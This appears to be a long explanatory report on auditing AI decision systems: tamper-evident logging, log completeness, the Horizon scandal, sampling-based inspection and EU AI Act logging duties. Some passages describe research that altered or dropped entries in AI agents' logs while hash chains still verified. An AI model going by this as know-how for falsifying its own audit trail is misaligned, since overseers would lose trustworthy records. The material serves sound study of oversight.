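A technically complete trace can still show very little about the people involved. Suppose a clerk approved the filter invoice at 10:45. A log entry that records only the approval doesn't show whether the clerk opened the PDF, had permission to stop the payment, or believed somebody else had already checked the terms.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that people don't exercise, and that logs of system events miss these failures. It proposes recording who held authority at each stage, the system's intended and actual roles, where people were meant to check, how they corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision.

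One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. A transcript would show the wrong advice, but not who at the airline was responsible for keeping the chatbot consistent with the fare policy.

Other work supports a more modest version of this argument. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a record can formally meet a logging duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes an existing security standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation, under which a record should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *Traccia* attaches the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to the trace.

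It can be difficult to add users' identities to a log later. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software company that set up tracing for its language-model features in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Staff could then inspect each model call, but the system recorded only which customer organisation had made it, not which person. Identifying individual users would have required changing how they log in, and it raised privacy concerns.

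The evidence for the fuller proposal is thin, since its other example is an invented hiring process and nobody has measured how many failures the extra fields would expose. Some of those fields also depend on people describing their own conduct, and a box that a clerk ticks for every invoice soon means nothing. The filter company could start with facts that software can record automatically: whether the clerk opened the PDF, which fields were on the screen, what the clerk changed, and whether the clerk had permission to refuse. Over a month, these records would also show the reader's actual role. If clerks accept 6,490 of 6,500 flagged invoices without opening the PDF, the reader is making the decisions, even if company policy calls its answers suggestions.

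## What makes a log trustworthy, and who should hold it?

Suppose the filter company asks its model vendor to compensate it for missed discounts. The only evidence is a log that the filter company wrote and stored, so the vendor has good reason to ask whether the log is reliable.

Others can rely on a log only if nobody has altered its entries, none are missing, and each was true when written. The first condition fails if someone changes "2% within ten days" to "no discount" a week later, and the third fails if the software records that a clerk opened the PDF when nobody did. An entry is true if it matches what happened, so an accurate record of a wrong answer from the model is still true.

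### How a hash chain exposes alteration

In a hash chain, software calculates a hash for each entry, a fingerprint like the checksums described earlier, from the entry itself and the hash before it. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, uses essentially this formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two pieces of data. A toy hash function makes the steps easy to follow. It starts from 0 and, for each payment, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

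| Entry | Payment | Calculation before dividing by 97 | Hash | Hash if entry 2 were $950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | 0 × 7 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | $450 | 36 × 7 + 450 = 702 | 23 | 38 |
| 3 | $2,000 | 23 × 7 + 2,000 = 2,161 | 27 | 35 |

If someone changes $450 to $950 and leaves the hashes alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 38 for entry 2 instead of 23. The toy function is easy to fool, since changing the amount to $547 still gives 23. Real functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible values that no one knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

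But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change. The chain 36, 38, 35 is just as consistent as the original. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid but shorter chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log, because the same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider. If the outsider has a record of "three entries, 27", neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match it.

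Checking one entry in a long chain means recalculating many hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the company can prove that C is in the log by supplying C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker calculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving one entry in a month of 100,000 invoices takes 17 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof from a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes. The filter company could prove one entry to a supplier without showing that supplier anyone else's invoices.

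Finally, the company can send the root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The service never sees the invoices. Its signature proves that the root existed by that time, so any later change to the entries will show. If the company does this only at midnight, staff can still rewrite the day's entries until then.

The outsider must also have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but relies on Amazon as the operator. That is fine when two Amazon customers are in dispute, but not when Amazon is a party.

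### Omitted and false entries

None of these methods can detect an entry that was missing or false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent whose software kept a hash-chained log of its own work. They made the software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 because the software had calculated the hashes from whatever it logged.

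Logs can also lose entries without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs showed that calls were missing.

Reading a log carefully often fails to reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and panels of three people whether anyone had tampered with them. The AI model with the fewest false alarms recognised 49% of the altered logs, and the panels, deciding by majority, recognised 37%.

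A second record, written by separate software, worked far better. The researchers recorded all traffic between the agent's software and the model, along with every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then checked this record and the agent's log against each other. On one set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exemptions. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may differ in a payment system.

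A second record can contain the same error as the first if both come from the same source. Suppose the filter company's scanning software crops the discount line off a page before sending it to the model. The company's log and the model vendor's copy will match because both contain the cropped page. The supplier's original email would show the missing line.

### Testing whether a log is complete

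A company can test whether its log is complete by comparing it with business records that the logging software does not write. If the filter company's mail system received 100,000 invoices in November and the log contains 99,940 decisions, at least 60 entries are missing. Equal totals would not prove that the log is complete, because 60 duplicates could hide 60 missing entries. The company should therefore match invoices individually. It can find omissions by tracing each received invoice to the log, and invented or duplicate entries by tracing each log entry back to a received invoice.

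Software can match all 100,000 invoices, whereas an auditor who traced 25 at random would have only a 1.5% chance of picking at least one of the 60.

The choice of outside record also matters. A bank statement lists only invoices the company paid, so it can't reveal a missing log entry for an invoice that the software wrongly rejected. A lender that checks its log against the loans it made won't notice missing refusals, so it has to start from the loan applications it received.

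*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao argues that the auditor should call the fourth email undecidable, rather than report a violation, unless another record identifies the sender.

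Zhao also proves that such claims are easier to refute than to support. A single email from the agent refutes the claim if a complete approval log shows no approval for it. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. The agent's own log can't provide that, because a log that omits an unapproved email looks exactly like the log of an agent that never sent one.

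Customers can't assume a large vendor's log is complete. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Microsoft's product for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative changes for at least four weeks in 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft fixed the problem, but in later tests two of the four affected types of change were again not logged reliably. Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce this.

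Knowles, a researcher at the security company Datadog, found the gap by making the changes and waiting a day for the entries to appear. Any customer can run the same test without access to the vendor's systems. Customers should repeat it regularly, because the fault partly came back.

### The Horizon records

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its British branches in 2000. Fujitsu operated the system, which used no machine learning. When Horizon calculated that a branch should have more cash than it had, the Post Office made the sub-postmaster who ran the branch pay the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

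Fujitsu kept audit data that included every keystroke made in a Post Office branch. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling in a lawsuit by sub-postmasters, called these data the best available evidence of what had happened. But sub-postmasters had no access to them, and could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. The Post Office could request the audit data, but Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance, and some internal documents suggested that this discouraged requests.

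The Post Office often relied on management data, which were less detailed than the audit data. In October 2012, the management data indicated that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied reversing the payment, and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data then showed that he was right. Fraser observed that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the reversal, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed and no one would have discovered the error.

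Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the sub-postmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no log of these privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it logged only when they signed on and off. Staff used one especially powerful kind of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and the court received very little detail about why.

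The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) quashed the convictions of 39 of 42 appellants. The court found that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove otherwise without the records they needed. One defendant, Seema Misra, remembered discrepancies on every day of her training. According to the full judgment, *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Post Office later said that the transaction logs for that period no longer existed.

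English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This puts a defendant at a disadvantage when the other side holds that evidence. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited comments on the rule.

Sub-postmasters needed a right to see the records about their own branches, and the Post Office should have been required to consult those records before accusing anyone. Better cryptography would have solved only a small part of the problem. A hash chain with outside timestamps could have exposed later changes to the audit data, but it would not have helped a sub-postmaster who never saw that data.

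### Evidence divided among suppliers

The Post Office had only one main supplier to ask, but several companies may contribute to a decision made with AI. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot points out that the organisation that has to explain the decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

The filter company's records might be divided as follows.

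| Party | What it holds | What a contract can require |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Prompt templates, output checks, processing code | A history of versions and notice of changes |
| Model vendor | Exact model version, its own copies of requests and answers | The version in every response, and access to retired versions for a fixed time |
| Cloud host | Records of who opened or changed stored files | Export of those records, kept for as long as the decision log |
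| Filter company | Original PDFs, thresholds, clerks' changes, payments | No contract needed, but it should keep these where the team running the reader can't edit them |

A contract should also set a price and a deadline for retrieving records, so that cost doesn't discourage investigation as it did with Horizon. It should stop routine deletion once a dispute begins, let an independent auditor see the records, bind subcontractors to the same terms, and still cover past decisions after the customer leaves. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write.

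A model vendor's copies can provide an independent check on a customer's own log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. But a vendor may keep no copies, and a contract can't recover records that were never made. Small customers often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but they can still use software separate from the application to save every request as it leaves their network and every answer as it enters.

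Contractual rights are also useless if the customer doesn't exercise them. The Post Office, for example, was entitled to any information about Horizon that Fujitsu held. A contract between a company and its vendor also gives no right of access to the applicant or claimant whom the decision affects, so the company has to grant that person access separately.

No single party should hold all the records. The team that runs the invoice reader can write the log, but the finance department should hold the mail and bank records used to test the log, and a timestamping service should sign the log's root hash each day. Splitting records between two departments is weaker than using an outsider, because the same managers may control both departments.

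### What privacy protection costs in evidence

A log detailed enough to reconstruct decisions also stores personal data. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen notes that AI logs often contain operators' names and users' inputs. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than necessary, while the EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some logs. Most of the filter company's invoices contain little about individuals, but a log of job applications might contain 100,000 people's addresses and employment histories, and a thief who copied it would get them all.

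The simplest protection is minimisation, or recording only what the organisation expects to need. If the filter company logs the extracted terms without the page, it stores less about its suppliers but can no longer tell a misreading from a bad scan. Minimisation works well for a second record used only to test completeness, because such a record may need just an identifier, a time and an amount.

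Redaction removes or masks sensitive details before storage. It prevents an exact replay, as in the earlier insurer example, and it can also hide discrimination. If an employer deletes names from its log of applications, nobody can use that log to test whether the model treated applicants differently because of their names.

*Mandato* keeps hashes in place of sensitive values. A hash can be used to check the original value, but can't replace it if it is lost. A plain hash also protects short values poorly. There are only a billion possible nine-digit identity numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random secret to each value before hashing prevents this, but the organisation then has to store the secret safely too.

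The application can preserve more evidence by encrypting each person's data with a different key and having another department hold the keys. If the hash chain covers the encrypted data, the organisation can erase one person's information by destroying that person's key, and the chain will still verify. But investigations take longer because two departments have to cooperate, and accidentally losing a key permanently destroys the evidence it protects.

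Deleting logs after a set period limits how much a thief can steal, but also how late a person can effectively complain. A company can delete in stages, for example by keeping full inputs until most disputes have surfaced and then only the outcome, the model version and the hashes. After the first deletion, it can still prove that a decision took place but can't examine why. It also has to exempt records in open disputes from deletion, including those where someone has complained but not yet sued.

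Access logs record who reads the decision log without reducing the evidence it holds. However, they create more personal data, about employees, and somebody has to review them. They should record which entries each person opened or exported. Before 2015, Fujitsu recorded only sign-on and sign-off times, which don't show what anyone did in between.

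## How many decisions must be inspected, and how often?

To find out how often the document reader was right, someone has to compare a sample of past decisions with the correct answers, because even a complete and accurate log doesn't show this. Doing this on a schedule is called periodic inspection. The sample size depends mostly on the tolerable error rate, and the time between samples affects how long a new fault can go undetected.

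### The sample size when no errors turn up

Suppose the filter company will tolerate errors on 1% of invoices, and an inspector reads n invoices and finds them all correct. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants this chance to be no more than 5% when p is 1%, so that a reader with that error rate would rarely pass. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

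| Tolerable error rate | Invoices to inspect, all correct | Clerk time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The number of invoices the company processes doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 299 is as good for ten million invoices as for 100,000. Large systems therefore need only a small fraction of their decisions inspected.

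If a sample of n decisions contains no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public tests for harmful outputs. If a model produces a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding none. Seven of the eight tests the paper reviews have at least 299 prompts, enough to show with 95% confidence that the harmful-output rate is below 1% if none are found. The largest has 2,100, too few to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

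The formula rests on three assumptions: random selection, a correct answer for every item, and a stable error rate.

Random selection means drawing individual invoices by chance from the full list for the period. Taking ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers is easier, but invoices from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together. Lonkar warns that treating them as independent can badly understate the uncertainty. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 invoices give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

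The inspector also has to be right. If the inspector notices only 80% of errors, the company needs 373 clean invoices instead of 299 to support the same 1% limit. Lonkar recommends that two people work out the answers for critical fields independently, and that a third step settle disagreements. When the page itself is ambiguous, Lonkar would record the answer as ambiguous instead of forcing a choice.

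A stable error rate matters because a sample estimates the average over the period it came from. If the invoice reader made no errors for three weeks and then got 4% of invoices wrong in the fourth, the monthly average would be 1%, a poor predictor of next week's error rate.

### Samples that contain errors

Requiring an error-free sample works badly for a model known to make mistakes. Suppose the filter company sets its tolerable error rate at 5%. Its invoice reader has an actual error rate of 2%, well within that limit, but has only a 30% chance of getting 59 invoices in a row right (0.98⁵⁹). The company would therefore reject an acceptable reader about 70% of the time.

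The company can fix this by inspecting more invoices and allowing some errors. With 208 invoices and up to five errors allowed, a reader that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance for one that is wrong 2% of the time rises to about 76%. The extra 149 invoices take a clerk about five hours to inspect. The company has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it looks at the results. Otherwise it could keep inspecting until the figures look good.

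The company needs a larger sample to estimate the error rate more precisely. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen invoices contain an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The company can then reject a claim that the invoice reader meets a 1% limit, but it can't tell whether the reader meets a 2.5% limit.

Reading 1,000 invoices takes 33 hours, so it is tempting to let a second model do the inspection. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the share of outputs that such a judge flags as a noisy version of the true error rate, which depends on how often the judge flags wrong outputs and how often it flags right ones. The true rate is

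p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The checking model described earlier caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct invoices, so it flagged 6.5% of all invoices. The formula gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%, which is the true error rate. But if the company believed that the false-alarm rate was 4%, it would calculate an error rate of 3.3%, and at 6% it would calculate 0.7%. Someone therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, on invoices that people have read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly warns that unless a person checks the flags, the false-alarm rate limits how low an error rate the inspection can confirm.

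### Bad groups inside a good average

Suppose the invoice reader makes errors on all 500 monthly invoices from one supplier and on 300 of the other 99,500. Its overall error rate is 0.8%, so it meets a 1% limit even though it gets every invoice from that supplier wrong. A random sample of 299 has a 22% chance of including none of the supplier's invoices. If it includes one or two, the inspector may put those errors down to chance.

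A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each group, such as each layout, supplier or type of claim. To estimate the overall error rate, the company then has to weight each group's result by its share of all items. Suppose an inspector reads 100 invoices in each of three layouts and finds one error in layout A, none in B and eight in C. The unweighted error rate is nine in 300, or 3%. But A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of all invoices, so the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.2 × 8%, or 2.1%.

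Testing many groups separately requires inspecting many more items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains how to keep the overall risk of a false assurance at 5% by dividing that risk among the groups. With ten groups and a 1% limit, each group needs 528 clean items instead of 299. The number per group grows slowly as groups are added, but the total for ten is 5,280. The filter company might reasonably accept a looser limit for small suppliers, but an agency deciding benefit claims would find that harder to defend if the small groups were, for example, people with a particular disability.

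The most important division is between decisions the application approved automatically and those it sent to a person. Clerks already read the second group, so inspecting only that group takes almost no extra work, but it misses the errors nobody has had a chance to correct. In the earlier example with a confidence threshold of 0.90, the clerks' 5,000 invoices contain 1,050 errors and the 95,000 paid automatically contain 950. Inspecting only the clerks' queue would give an error rate of 21% and no information about the other 950 errors.

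If a vendor's update makes the reader more confident but no more accurate, the queue gets shorter because fewer invoices go to clerks, but more errors go straight to payment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents deployed by companies, found teams that guard against this by having experts review the outputs in which an AI judge has low confidence, along with a random share of the high-confidence ones.

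### How quickly inspection detects a change

Suppose a clerk at the filter company reads 100 random invoices each week, which takes a little over three hours, and raises an alarm if six or more contain errors. At the usual 2% error rate, the chance of an alarm in any given week is 1.5%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 65 weeks. The next table shows what happens if the error rate rises and stays high, assuming about 23,000 invoices a week.

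| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average time to the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 12.4 weeks | about 2,850 |
| 5% | 38% | 2.6 weeks | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 94% | 1.1 weeks | about 1,950 |

The smallest rises in the error rate do the most damage before anyone notices, because they take the longest to distinguish from ordinary variation. Combining several weeks of results makes small rises easier to detect but can delay the response to large ones.

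Lowering the alarm threshold to five errors would catch the rise to 5% after 1.8 weeks instead of 2.6, avoiding nearly 600 errors. But false alarms would then occur about once every 20 weeks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If a clerk reads another 200 invoices, a false alarm takes a day's work. If the company stops paying suppliers, a false alarm is much more disruptive, and staff will start looking for reasons to ignore the alarm.

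### When the right answer comes late or never

An inspector can check an invoice at any time because the terms are printed on it. For many other decisions, the right answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives loan default and fraud as examples. Fraud may come to light only when a customer disputes a charge.

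When outcomes take time to appear, recent decisions look better than they are. If a bank counts last month's loans as successes because nobody has defaulted yet, its model will look excellent every month. The bank should instead compare loans at the same age. For example, it could calculate the share of each month's new borrowers who miss a payment within three months. Missed payments give an earlier warning than defaults, although some borrowers who miss a payment later catch up. The bank may have replaced the model by the time the final outcomes are known.

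A refused loan has no repayment outcome, so a bank can check its credit model's predictions only against the loans it approved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that this overstates the model's performance, because those loans went to the applicants the model considered safest. Reweighting the approved loans to resemble all applicants can help if the bank's decisions depended only on information in its records. It fails if, say, a manager refused people because of court judgments that the records don't show. Reweighting also can't supply evidence about kinds of applicants the bank never approves.

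The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose a bank would refuse 40,000 people a year but lends to a random 400 of them. If 100 of the 400 default, the bank can estimate that about 25% of everyone it would refuse would default, give or take four percentage points, and that most of the rest would be good customers. If each default costs $5,000, the experiment costs $500,000, less the interest from the 300 who repay. The 100 who default are also worse off, so a lender might make smaller loans or include only applicants just below the cutoff, though it would then learn nothing about those further below.

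Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample of randomly approved loans from real micro-lending, which is rare in this field. They used it to test a cheaper method that combines the known outcomes with prior estimates of how refused applicants would have behaved. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept improved profit by about 8%. However, a lender that has never approved anyone at random has little to base those prior estimates on.

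Some decisions, such as releasing prisoners or authorising surgery, cannot be approved at random. For these, an organisation can have experts decide a sample of cases again without seeing the model's answer. This works well where the case file is enough to determine the right answer, as it is for many benefit claims. For a refused loan, an expert can establish whether the bank followed its policy, but can only guess whether the applicant would have repaid. The expert and the model may also share biases if they learned from the same past decisions.

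### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Several statistical methods try to estimate a model's current accuracy from its inputs and outputs alone. Each depends on an assumption about what has changed.

Importance weighting, like the earlier estimate based on the invoice reader's error rate for each layout, assumes that the mix of cases has changed but that each kind of case behaves as before. Suppose a music service's model for predicting which subscribers will leave is less accurate for inactive users. If the share of inactive users appears to grow, importance weighting lowers the estimate of the model's accuracy. But the cause may be a software fault that fails to match some users with their listening records and so records their activity as zero. Those users still behave like active ones, so the estimate is wrong.

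Optimal transport makes roughly the opposite assumption, that the records have changed but the people haven't. It matches each new record to a similar old one and uses the old record's outcome. This works for the software fault, but it fails when users actually become less active and more likely to leave.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on such a model. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

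| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software lost activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did very well when its assumption held. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore propose first identifying the data faults, then reproducing them and the change in population in old cases with known outcomes. This generally gave better estimates, but the researchers knew what the faults were because they had introduced them. In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

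Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. If the invoice reader's scores are calibrated and average 0.98, about 2% of its answers should be wrong. Companies need these estimates when their data change, but *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that both calibration and confidence-based accuracy estimates get worse when that happens.

Any formula will need an assumption about what has changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a related problem, where a model must give a set of possible answers that is reliable for every class. If anything may have changed, inputs without answers aren't enough to certify the result, so someone has to check a sample. The estimates are still useful between inspections, for instance to decide which group of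 invoices to read next.

### Fixed test sets

Random inspection finds a fault only after it has affected real invoices. To catch one earlier, a company can keep a fixed set of invoices with known answers and rerun it whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the prompt. Software developers call this a regression test. Repeating the test takes little effort because people have to work out the answers only once.

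A single overall score from such a test can be misleading. Suppose the old reader got 20 of 1,000 test invoices wrong and the new one gets 18 wrong. The new one may have fixed 14 of the old errors and made 12 new ones. If all 12 are on invoices from one supplier, the update has replaced scattered errors with a systematic one. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore recommends scoring each category of risk separately and blocking an update if any category falls below its limit.

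The researchers tried this on a small scale with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks that required a strict output format changed more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the vendor, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. A company should therefore run the old version several times to learn how much its answers vary before blaming an update.

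*RADE* (2026) suggests also measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or passing the case to a person. This measure needs no answer key and shows which cases to inspect. It would miss an error where one version reads "2% within ten days" as "no discount" but both versions pay the invoice automatically, so the company should also compare the extracted fields.

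Even a careful vendor's tests can miss a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction that the company added to its programming tool's prompt to limit the length of the model's replies. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the company released the change on April 16. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt. Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, about an earlier group of faults, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

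Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. Suppliers adopt new layouts, so last year's invoices become less like this year's. Staff adjust the prompt until it does well on the test, which makes the score too optimistic. Suppose they try 20 prompts that all have a true error rate of 2%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will get only about 1.2% of the 1,000 test invoices wrong by luck. In practice the prompts will share many errors, so the effect will be smaller.

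Lonkar proposes keeping a sealed set that nobody uses to choose between versions. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a lasting set and a fresh one. The filter company could do this with little extra work, because its weekly inspection already produces 100 new invoices with known answers. If the reader does well on the old set and badly on the new invoices, the old set is out of date.

### By the calendar or after an event

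In COSO's illustrative case "The Disappearing Clause", a legal team's quarterly monitoring caught a vendor's faulty update, and the team undid it within 24 hours. But the 24 hours began only when the team noticed the fault. A fault that can start at any time will run for an average of six and a half weeks before the next quarterly check. At the filter company, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% would produce about 4,500 extra errors in that time, and about 9,000 if the fault began just after a check. The day spent restoring the old version would add only about 140.

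Spreading the same work over the year would prevent many errors. Reading 1,300 invoices once a quarter takes as long as reading 100 a week, but the weekly check would stop this fault after about 1,800 extra errors on average.

Checking whenever the system or its inputs change can be faster still. COSO suggests sampling a data-extraction tool's accuracy every month and also reviewing the tool whenever the vendor or model changes or document formats drift. When the filter company hears of an update, it could hold automatic payments until a clerk has read 208 of the new version's results and found no more than five errors. Enough invoices would arrive within half an hour, and the clerk would need about seven hours to read the results. It would be better to run the new version alongside the old one before any payment depends on it.

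Event-triggered checks work only if somebody knows about the event, and vendors don't announce every update. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that gradually stops following an instruction while every technical measure looks normal. It recommends running regression tests continuously, not just before a release. Scheduled checks are also the only protection against an error that has been there since installation.

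The filter company therefore needs both. It could rerun the fixed test set every night and before each prompt change, read 100 random invoices every week, and read 208 more after any known update. In a week without updates, this takes a clerk about three and a half hours, plus time to look at any test answers that have changed.

There is no agreed schedule for inspecting AI decisions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the right frequency, and whether time or events should determine it, as open questions in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers. They also found no settled way to choose baselines and alarm levels. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases the frequency on the model, the availability of new data and the model's importance to the bank,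 but gives no interval.

### What organisations actually do

Surveys suggest that many organisations fall well short of such a schedule. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems. About 77% said they monitored their systems in use. Monitoring here included response times and server load, so the share who check whether the answers are right is probably lower. Most respondents came from LinkedIn or a paid survey site, and over a third lived in Pakistan, so the results may not apply to large companies elsewhere.

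*Measuring Agents in Production* combines a survey with 20 detailed case studies. In 75% of the cases, the team had no test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring in use, and comparing versions with live users. Among the 31 survey responses about evaluating deployed agents, 74% mentioned people checking outputs and 52% mentioned a model acting as judge. Some teams had good reasons for lacking a test set. One team automates insurance approvals and gets its real feedback only through later financial losses or delays for patients. In regulated fields, building test data took months.

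Fixing a problem also adds to the delay. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents needed one or two days to identify and fix a problem, and about 40% needed between three days and more than a week. If the filter company took five working days to correct a reader whose error rate had risen to 5%, roughly another 700 faulty invoices would go through, unless it sent every invoice to a clerk in the meantime.

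## What do laws, supervisors and standards require?

The filter company could skip every inspection described so far without breaking the EU's AI Act, because reading supplier invoices is not one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk. That would change if the company used a model to screen job applicants in Europe. Banks and medicine manufacturers have their own rules. Some of these rules require an organisation to compare a model's outputs with the right answers. An organisation can satisfy others by keeping complete records, even if the recorded decisions are wrong.

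### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

High-risk systems under the Act include those used in hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text on logging, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in daily use.

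Article 12 doesn't list the fields that a hiring or credit model must log. It sets a minimum record only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. That record consists of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An inspector could use it to count false matches but not missed ones, because it leaves out the faces of wanted people whom the system failed to recognise.

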